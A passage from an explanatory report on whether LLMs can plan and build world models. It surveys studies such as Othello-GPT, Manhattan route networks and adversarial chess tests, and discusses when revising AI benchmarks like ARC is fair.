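These totals treat planning as a single ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested that assumption with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and the chance of a right answer is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

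A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. When a question draws on two abilities, the researcher has to decide how they combine. If strength in one can make up for weakness in the other, the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d), where σ is the logistic function, θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, and d is the question's overall difficulty. If a correct answer requires both abilities, the chance is σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each ability.

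Suppose a model's first ability exceeds what a question demands by 3, and its second falls short by 2. If the abilities can make up for each other, the chance of a right answer is σ(1), or about 73%. If the question requires both, the chance is 0.95 × 0.12, or about 11%.

Huang and colleagues fitted these formulas to models' answers to 1,040 questions about planning tasks. The version with two abilities, both required, fitted best after a penalty for its extra complexity, but the improvement was modest. That version correctly predicted 86.1% of the results the researchers had held back, compared with 84.7% for the version with one ability.

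One ability, called operational reasoning, is working out whether an action is possible now and what it would change. It improved as models got larger and when they wrote out their reasoning. The other, called structural enumeration, is working out which facts could ever become true and which must become true at some point in any successful plan. It stayed roughly the same.

Huang and colleagues tested this interpretation by giving the model Qwen3.5-27B a complete, correct list of what was reachable. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 70% on questions about reachable facts. But it rose only from 7% to 10% on questions about which actions could ever become possible, and it fell slightly on questions about which facts must be true at some point in every plan. So the model's difficulty with the last two kinds of question must involve more than making the list.

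The study tested only open models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger proprietary models might behave differently, so "does not improve with scale" applies only to the range of sizes they tested.

Their result is compatible with Gemini's success, because a solver can find one route to a goal without listing everything it could reach. To show that no route exists, it has to work out what is out of reach, and o1 was bad at identifying impossible tasks. So "can they plan?" may have one answer for finding a plan that works and another for detecting when there isn't one. The competition results are evidence only about finding plans.

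*BANGLAPLAN* (2026) provides some newer evidence on impossible tasks. It describes a test, written in Bangla, in which models make plans and decisions under constraints and some tasks have no valid answer, though this isn't classical planning. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 98.7% of the tasks exactly right, so it can't have missed many of the impossible ones. Without reasoning, no model scored above 31%, and most did worse than a program that answered "infeasible" every time.

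### Kambhampati's current position

In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) accepted that reasoning models were "a clear step up" on planning tasks. They attributed the gains to training that rewards answers that pass a program's check. In their view, this training gradually turns reasoning into retrieval, as the model learns to guess what the checker would accept. They left open whether reasoning models had moved beyond retrieval.

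In a 2026 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues repeat their doubts about chains of thought and argue that trust should rest on checking the solution itself. They cite their own experiment, in which people who saw a model's chain of thought were more likely to accept wrong answers. Kambhampati returned to the subject in July 2026 in *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*, an invited talk to planning researchers.

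Kambhampati accepts that the best models produce valid plans, but he disputes how to describe the process and when to rely on the result. He still recommends using an LLM to propose plans and a separate program to check them, much as he did in 2023, when his group showed that GPT-4 could correct 41 of 50 failed Blocksworld plans using error feedback from VAL.

"Retrieval" now covers much more than it did, however. In 2023 the retrieval explanation predicted that models would fail when the names changed, and they did. If it also covers new plans for large tasks with meaningless names, it needs another prediction to remain a rival explanation. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest one, that a model trained on problems of one size soon gets worse on larger ones. Outsiders can't easily test this on the leading models, because they don't know which planning problems the developers used in training.

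### Why this dispute is closer to closure

Kambhampati and Corrêa both come from the planning field and accept its definition of a plan. Their groups used the same program, VAL, to check the models' answers, so they didn't need to argue about whether a particular plan was correct. By contrast, in the disputes over understanding and reasoning, people can agree on every test result and still disagree about what those words mean.

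The sceptics had said in advance that replacing ordinary names with random ones would separate planning from recall, and they had shown that early models failed this version of the test. When a later model did nearly as well with random names as with ordinary ones, the sceptics could not easily call the test too lenient. Researchers could also keep generating new tasks and larger ones, so the test remained useful long after models had mastered problems with five blocks.

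Corrêa and colleagues write that the question "can LLMs plan?" is "settling". That seems right if the question is whether an LLM can, on its own, find valid plans for new tasks of this kind, since the evidence leaves no good case that it can't. The evidence doesn't extend to planning a wedding or a company's strategy, where nobody can supply a complete list of actions and effects for a program to check the plan against.

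Some planning researchers are using LLMs differently. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) favour having LLMs write planners, which are programs that people can verify and then run on a whole family of problems with little compute and little or no further help from the LLM.

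## World models

To plan, a system has to work out what each action would change, and many researchers call whatever it uses for this a world model. The term has at least two other common meanings, a record of the current state and a compact theory. For a spacecraft, a record of the current state holds its position and speed. A simulator, which can be used for planning, starts from such a record and predicts where the craft will go if the engine fires for ten seconds. A compact theory, such as Newton's law of gravitation, applies to the craft's motion and also to problems that look quite different, such as predicting the height of the tides.

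A system can have one of these without the others, so people who agree on what a network does can still disagree about whether it has a world model.

### Definitions in use

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, surveyed the field and found no definition that everyone accepts. The version they write down is a simulator, a learned function

p(s′, o′, r | s, a),

which gives the probability of each next state s′, observation o′ and reward r when a system takes action a in state s. Other researchers ask for less or for much more. *WorldFoundry* (2026) requires a lasting record of the environment, predictions of how it will change, and different predictions for different actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a world model to handle data from all the senses, which excludes anything trained only on text. As *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out,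 a paper can report strong progress under one meaning that nobody can compare with progress under another.

Even the simulator definition is empty until somebody specifies which world the model represents. Every LLM meets it if the "world" is the text so far and the only action is to add a token, but nobody in this dispute uses "world" in that sense.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known critics of LLMs, defines a world model more strictly, as a system that predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Polytechnique Insights' *Will world models transform AI* explains that he also wants the system to make this prediction in an abstract space. For example, a system that predicts whether a glass will fall off a table should not have to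 predict every glint of light on it.

LeCun argues that an agent can't choose actions well, or safely, unless it can predict their consequences, and that almost no current system can. He thinks the solution is to train on video, sound and other noisy data, and that LLMs are a dead end. He has a stake in this as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build world models.

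The planning results count against part of LeCun's claim. A model that finds valid plans with hundreds of steps, in tasks with meaningless names, must be keeping track of what each action changes, at least in its written working. But the prompts for those tasks list the effects of every action, whereas LeCun is talking about the physical world, where no such list is provided.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds the opposite view. Melanie Mitchell quotes him in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* as saying that text is "a projection of the world", so a network that learns to predict text learns a compressed, usable representation of the world behind it. Mitchell also describes a scale, proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, that sorts models by the questions they can answer. For the solar system, a look-up table can answer only questions whose answers somebody has stored. A map shows which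 planet is nearest the sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can work out how Earth's orbit would change if the sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell thought that an LLM that tracks who is doing what in a story might have something like an orrery, but she knew of little evidence that LLMs contain detailed causal simulators.

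### A definition that experiments can check

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed a weaker definition that researchers can test by looking inside a network. Their definition covers only the record of the current state and deliberately leaves out the effects of actions.

In a simple example game, three coins lie in a row, all showing heads. Each move is a number from 1 to 3 that turns over the corresponding coin. A move is legal unless it turns over the last coin showing heads. A network learns from lists of moves to predict which moves are legal next, but its input never includes the state of the coins.

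| Part of the definition | In the coin game |
|---|---|
| World, W | The three coins |
| Observation, α | Writing down the moves |
| Input, X | The list 1, 2, 1 |
| Internal state, Z | The network's activity after it has read the list |
| Model of the world, M | Heads, tails, heads |
| Output, Y | The legal next moves: 1, 2 and 3 |

There are two routes from the coins to M. A person can look at the coins and note which show heads; call this function φ. Or a researcher can write down the moves (α), run the network as far as its internal state (f₁), and read three values off that state with a function g, called a probe. The network contains a world model if both routes give the same result, at least to a good approximation:

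φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The internal state then preserves the structure of the process that produced the data. Whenever the coins change, the part of the state that the probe reads changes to match.

Almost any network would satisfy this equation as it stands. A complicated enough probe could compute the position of the coins from the moves by itself, and the result would show nothing about the network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require both φ and g to be simple. Often g must be linear, meaning it can only take weighted sums of the network's activity.

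The model must also be "learned", so an equally simple function must not be able to read M straight from the input. In the coin game, a weighted sum can't do this. It can count how often coin 1 was turned over, but the coin shows heads if that number is even, and no weighted sum separates even numbers from odd ones.

It should also be "emergent", which rules out reading M from the output. If a network's task were to report the coins, finding them represented inside it would not be surprising. Here the output isn't enough to identify the board, because all three moves are legal on four different boards.

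Finally, the model may be "causal", meaning that the network uses it. Suppose the probe reads tails, heads, heads, and a researcher alters the internal state until the probe reads tails, tails, heads. If the model is causal, the network should stop predicting move 3. The model is causally complete if M determines the whole output, but it can also be causal for just one aspect of the output. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single neuron that tracked whether an Amazon review was positive. When they set its value, the network wrote positive or negative text accordingly, although the neuron didn't determine each letter.

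Under this definition, a perfect score is not enough to show that a program has a world model. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored list of all possible games, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence for an internal record comes from the game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. An arbitrary token stood for each square, so the tokens themselves didn't show which squares were neighbours, or even that there was a board.

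One version of the model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the random-game version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every training game that began with it, and retrained the model. Its predictions were illegal only 0.02% of the time.

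They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer got only 1.7% wrong on the version trained on random games, but about 25% wrong on the untrained network. The untrained network's activity also depends on the moves, so a probe that was working out the board by itself should have done well on both.

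The most important experiment changed the network's internal representation of the board. The researchers adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output showed a board with one disc altered, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missed legal moves and illegal ones. Without the adjustment, the average was 2.68. The model did just as well on boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors, against 2.59). A model that relied on remembered games would have had no games to draw on for those boards, so this is strong evidence that it computes its moves from the represented board.

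The need for a more complex probe left some doubt about how simple the representation was. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed that doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that Othello-GPT stores each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the code for a black disc changes with every move. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Adding a fixed vector to the network's activity was then enough to edit its representation of the board, with 0.10 errors per position. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

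Nanda and colleagues also found that in the second half of a game, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the full board right. Most empty squares are legal late in a game, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict legal moves. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use the board together with some shortcuts. By the 2025 definition, the network has a causal but incomplete world model.

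### A map of Manhattan

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

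Their own test compares histories, the sequences of moves that lead to a state. Two histories that lead to the same state should allow exactly the same continuations. In the coin game, the histories 1, 2 and 2, 1 both leave only coin 3 showing heads, so the same continuations are legal after both. Histories that lead to different states should differ in at least one continuation, though perhaps not in the next move. For example, every next move is legal after either 1 or 2 alone, but the continuation 2, 3 is legal only after 2, because after 1 it would turn over the last head.

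Vafa and colleagues applied this to directions between intersections in Manhattan, based on records of taxi rides. They trained separate networks on shortest routes, shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and random walks. After training, 96% to 99% of the routes the networks produced were valid, and 97% of those from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Same state, same continuations | Different states told apart |
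|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, altered distances | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The test of identical states is harsh. It counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. If one turn had a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another, that pair of histories failed completely. Training only on efficient routes also does little to raise the probability a network gives to legal but wasteful turns.

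Detours are better evidence because they don't depend on a cut-off for what counts as allowed. The researchers sometimes forced a network to take the legal turn it rated least likely, then let it continue. When they did this at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% of turns it fell to 6%. The network trained on random walks still completed about half its routes when 75% of turns were forced.

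Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It had streets in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate, and the map they drew from those routes was much closer to the real one. So occasional errors in reading out an accurate map don't fully explain the network's mistakes.

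On the same tests, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well, while the version trained on championship games failed to recognise most pairs of openings that lead to the same board. A network seems to learn the rules better from games that include many odd positions than from games played to win.

Vafa and colleagues also tested LLMs on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often allowed different continuations, and it scored only 21% on the test of identical states. The best of the eight models, all now obsolete, scored 53%.

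### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton found the force that causes this motion, and his law of gravitation also covers objects falling on Earth. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's law.

Researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as F = G m₁m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already used this law should have learned the task quickly, but this one's predictions were poor. The researchers searched for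 formulas that fit the predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

The general method is to train a network on something new and see how it generalizes. In the coin game, a researcher would give each board a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network on a few labelled histories. A network that uses the board should then give the same label to any two histories that lead to the same board. In Othello, a trained network of the same general type as Othello-GPT scored 0.70 out of 1 on this test, no better than the 0.71 of an untrained one. The trained network tended to treat different boards as the same when they had the same legal moves, as if it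 had recovered just "enough of" the board to predict the next move.

This is consistent with the earlier probe results. A network can represent the board, and even use that representation to choose its moves, without building on it when it learns a new task.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit result partly to how the network received its data. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated symbols. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead and added noise during training. A network given 100 past positions then learned Kepler's solution, and linear probes could recover the dimensions of the ellipse from it almost perfectly. A network given only the last two positions learned something closer to Newton's solution, and probes could recover the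 force almost perfectly.

So the failure isn't inevitable for this kind of network. But probing for the force is an easier test than the one the first network failed, because Liu and colleagues didn't check whether their network could use the force in a new task. Their network also received only two positions. The force is roughly what bends the third position away from a straight line through the first two, so the network could hardly predict that position without computing something like the force.

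The network with the longer memory made better predictions, even though its theory was less general. Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient.

### Chess against an attacker

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a network sound if it never makes an illegal move after any legal sequence of moves. A single counterexample disproves soundness, so they built programs that play against the network to look for one. These programs play White and make only legal moves. The strongest one picks the move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

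They trained 24 small networks on chess games, varying the data and the training method. The networks with the most data chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games, but none of the 24 was sound. One network, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when White played the moves the network ranked highest, in 67% when White moved at random, and in 97% against the strongest attacker.

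A network trained on 16 million games between people seemed sturdier when games started from familiar openings, since the attacker succeeded in only about 39% of them. When games started with 60 random legal moves, the attacker succeeded in 86%. Many networks also became unreliable after about 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The rules of chess don't change at move 150, so this is good evidence that these networks relied on something other than the rules.

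Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the chess board and concluded that most of the networks made no use of what the probes read. When an attacker chose moves to confuse the probe, the network seldom made more mistakes. When networks trained on plenty of data made illegal moves, those moves were usually illegal on the probe's board as well, so the right information was available but the networks didn't use it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the probes read the last layer, where a network is about to output a move and may no longer be using the board. The Othello experiments, which did find that the board representation had a causal role, edited it from the middle layers onwards.

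### Pulleys

Findings from small networks trained on one game may not apply to an LLM that has learned from much of the internet. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus a test of mechanical understanding taken from psychology. The models read the source code of diagrams of pulley systems and had to work out how much each system reduced the force needed to lift a weight.

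The best model gave the exact answer 26% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. Its estimates rose with the true values, mostly because all the models tended to count pulleys. The models could usually tell a working system from a jumble of the same parts, scoring 0.8 where 1 is perfect. When the useless system was properly connected but passed no force to the weight, the score fell to 0.46, about the same as guessing.

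These models apparently had a rough record of how the parts were arranged but couldn't simulate how force would travel through them. They date from 2023 and 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

### Why both sides can accept every result

People who disagree about whether networks build world models can accept the same evidence, because they are making different kinds of claim. A defender who cites the edited Othello boards needs to show only that the network tracks and uses one part of the world over some range of situations, so a failure elsewhere doesn't refute the claim. A sceptic who cites the flyovers in Manhattan wants a model that holds up in every situation, or that carries over to new problems, and success on one more task isn't enough to show that.

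Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for a "local" world model that operates only in certain contexts, and they suspect that nobody will find more than local models in a general-purpose system. They focus on a network's internals, and contrast this with the work of Vafa and LeCun, which judges a system by its predictions. A brittle, partial model of Othello meets the 2025 definition but fails a test of soundness, and both verdicts are correct.

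Each camp would need to make more specific predictions than it has so far for an experiment to decide between them. A defender who follows Sutskever should predict that, with more data and computing power, networks will come to break the rules about as rarely in positions an attacker chose to trip them up as in ordinary ones. The networks should also give consistent answers to different questions about the same state, including questions they never trained on, and editing a network's internal state should change all those answers together.

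A sceptic should predict that the gap between ordinary and hostile positions will stay wide however large the network gets, and that each new kind of question will need its own training. LeCun would also have to expect systems trained to predict video in an abstract space to do better on the same test. He and the philosopher Jacob Browning have written that a system trained only on language could never come close to human intelligence, even if trained "until the heat death of the universe", but their claim does not include a test.

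In the chess experiments, more training data made the networks harder to beat, as a defender would expect, but random openings undid much of that gain, as a sceptic would expect. To settle the question, someone would have to predict how often the attacker would win against a network trained on ten or a hundred times as much data.

The pulley test is an easier place to start. On the pairs where both pulley systems are connected but only one can lift the weight, a defender should expect current models to choose correctly nearly every time, even with new arrangements of parts. A sceptic should expect them to do little better than guessing. People should take the test too. Many drivers who easily find their way around a city would draw a poor map of it, and a standard that they fail can't be what separates having a world model from lacking one.

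## When changing the standard is fair

A goalpost shift is a change in the standard for crediting a system with an ability, made after the system has met or nearly met the old standard. The phrase is usually an accusation, and AI sceptics face it when they respond to a success by asking for a harder test. The accusation is sometimes fair, but people use the phrase for at least five situations, and only one of them is evasive.

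Changing the standard is fair when models could pass the old test by a shortcut. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues studied language models that did well on a benchmark for judging whether one sentence implies another. They showed that the models were checking whether the two sentences shared words. It was then reasonable to ask for a better test, because the models had never done what the benchmark was meant to measure.

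A system can also pass a test without any trick because the test measures something narrower than its name suggests. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that beat the human average on some IQ tests. It could handle only a few common types of question, such as number series. These questions are informative about people because people who are good at them tend to be good at other things too.

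People sometimes find out what they meant by a word only when a machine nearly satisfies it. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay about when it is legitimate to revise a standard, describes a class discussion of whether a chatbot can be a friend. One student, who had friends they knew only through text, realised that these friends had always assumed they would meet if one of them was nearby, which nobody can assume about a chatbot.

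Changing a claim without saying so is evasive. Suppose someone said in 2020 that no machine would ever write a publishable poem, and now says that poems are easy and the real test is a novel. They may be right about novels, but listeners need to know that the prediction about poems was wrong in order to judge how far to trust the new one.

Finally, different people may have held different standards all along. If one critic says that a machine will understand language once it can translate, and another says that it can't understand anything without a body, a good translation program refutes only the first. An observer who treats the two as a single group of sceptics will think that the group has changed its standard. Something similar has happened with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system with roughly the range of abilities that people have. *Summits and Goalposts*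 quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observes that current systems surpass some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'.

Enthusiasts shift standards too, usually by lowering them. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, because 10 of 30 judges took it for a human. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and the gaps in its knowledge. The organisers took their pass mark of 30% from a forecast Turing made about the year 2000, but he never proposed that figure as proof of thinking.

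### Chess, conversation and common sense

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and hardly anyone concluded that it was intelligent. The writer Pamela McCorduck had already observed in her history of the field that each time researchers got a computer to do something new, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up this pattern as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet," and people now call it the AI effect.

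If that were a definition, no machine could ever be intelligent. The verdict on Deep Blue was still right. It won largely by examining up to 200 million positions a second, and it could only play chess. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored of chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He changed his standard, but he said so openly and explained what had changed his mind.

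Programs took longer to pass the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran it in the three-party form that Turing described. An interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of young person, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with the about 50% expected of a perfect imitation of a typical person. Without those instructions, they picked it 36% of the time.

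The same study gives a reason to doubt the test. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, got 23%, slightly more than GPT-4o, so a five-minute chat with an untrained interrogator is evidently quite a weak test. Many of the people who were unimpressed by the result had also rejected the test decades earlier, as John Searle did in 1980. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a given length, and argued that it would pass without any intelligence. People who already agreed with Searle or Block didn't change their standard, but those who endorsed the test until a machine passed it owe an explanation.

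Winograd schemas are a more awkward case, because their inventors abandoned them. Hector Levesque proposed them in 2011 as a better test than Turing's. In the best-known example, the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, and the question is what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque thought a machine that answered a series of such questions correctly would very probably be thinking, in the full sense we apply to people.

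The best entry in a 2016 contest got 58% right, and by 2019 language models were getting about 90%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Vid Kocijan and colleagues then accepted that machines had passed the test, but denied that this showed common sense. The colleagues included Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped Levesque develop the test.

This had some justification, because other researchers had found that word association was enough to solve some schemas. For example, "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators" is easy for a system that has learned only that "lions" and "predators" often occur together. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built a much larger set, WinoGrande, and used a program to filter out questions like this. The best model got 79%, compared with 94% for people. So word association explained part of the earlier success, but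 it explained less and less as models improved, and in 2023 GPT-4 got 87.5% on the filtered questions.

### Lakatos's criterion

Scientists face the same problem when an observation contradicts a theory. They usually keep the theory's central idea and adjust a lesser assumption, and they are often right to do so. In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos asked when such adjustments are respectable. He judged the whole series of them, which he called a research programme. He called a programme progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of these predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain away past failures.

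*Summits and Goalposts* illustrates the difference with two episodes from astronomy. Followers of Ptolemy believed everything circles the Earth and kept adding smaller circles to the planets' paths to fit the observations. The additions explained old data but didn't lead to new discoveries. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune.

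By the essay's criterion, a revised standard for AI is fair if the person who proposes it also makes a new prediction that could easily turn out false. The claim that early language models were only matching shared words met this criterion because it specified which sentences they would get wrong. Saying only that a model doesn't really understand does not meet it, because that claim includes no such prediction. The sceptics about planning did make a risky prediction, that random names would show the models couldn't plan, and they later had to retreat from part of their position.

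Predicting that today's models will fail a new test is not very risky if the designers built the test from tasks that today's models can't do. To be riskier, the prediction has to cover something the designers haven't seen, such as how future systems will do, or how the same systems will do on other tasks.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that people can often tell only afterwards which kind of programme they are in. A degenerating programme may recover, so Lakatos's criterion never requires anyone to give one up, and a sceptic who has been wrong five times can always ask for more time.

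We can judge whether a proposal is fair when it is made, even if it takes longer to find out whether it is right. After Neptune was found, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated its position, tried the same thing with Mercury. Mercury's orbit also deviated slightly from Newton's predictions, so in 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's theory of gravity explained the orbit in 1915. Proposing Vulcan was as fair as proposing Neptune, and anyone could have seen that in 1859, because in both cases Le Verrier said what astronomers should find if he was right.

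A single revision can be judged at the time, but a programme's merits depend on its record, so part of the objection still holds. A critic could make a risky prediction every year and be wrong every year, and each revision would be fair. It would be wrong to call that critic dishonest, but the repeated failures would be good reason to doubt the next prediction.

### The first two ARC tests

ARC, the set of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019, has had the longest series of revised standards in AI. Chollet began by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it had. By this definition, a program that plays chess brilliantly after millions of practice games is skilled but may not be very intelligent. Each ARC puzzle therefore has its own rule, so that memorised answers don't help.

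The definition led to a risky prediction that making language models bigger would not be enough, and this held up well for five years. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet wrote that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. But in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called the result surprising and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would have to change. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run the tests, LLMs that answer without reasoning first were still doing poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026.

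ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported o3's result and announced a successor test, ARC-AGI-2, that would be easy for people and harder for AI. This differs from moving the goalposts because the definition of intelligence stayed the same and Chollet gave a condition for stopping. He wrote at the time that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Each new version is therefore based on the falsifiable claim that such tasks still exist.

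The first test was also arguably narrower than its name suggested. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the latest version, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20% by brute force, with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Nobody thought this score measured how close the program was to general intelligence. The second test has a similar problem. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

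ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, with puzzles that require several rules in sequence or symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. People spend about 300 seconds on each, compared with 30 for the originals, so some of the extra difficulty may just be length. The benchmark stayed hard for AI systems for about a year. The winner of the 2025 contest, which limits how much computing entrants can use, scored 24%. But The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that by that December the start-up Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2.

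The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that some models score well because they were trained on puzzles like ARC's. A developer can have a model invent and solve such puzzles, check the answers automatically and train the model on the correct solutions. After millions of these puzzles, little in the real test might be new to the model. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and never mentioned ARC, yet the model referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers.

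The trace shows that the model had seen ARC material, which is unsurprising because the puzzles have been on the web since 2019. It doesn't show how much of the model's score came from that. The suspicion can be tested, though, because models that had mostly learned this type of puzzle should do badly on a type they hadn't seen.

### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation released that test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of 135 simple video games, 110 of them private. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and presses a key or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers also avoided letters, numbers and familiar objects such as keys, so that outside knowledge would be of little help.

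The score depends on how few actions a player uses. If a good human player needed h actions for a level and the model used a, the model's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

When the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 would get 1%. A low score can therefore mean that a model rarely wins or that it wins slowly. Later levels also count for more than earlier ones.

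ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported at launch, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." These figures are less comparable than they look, because the human one means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The average person scores much lower under the scoring formula, and OpenAI later estimated 48% for the public games. The gap was still enormous, since the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

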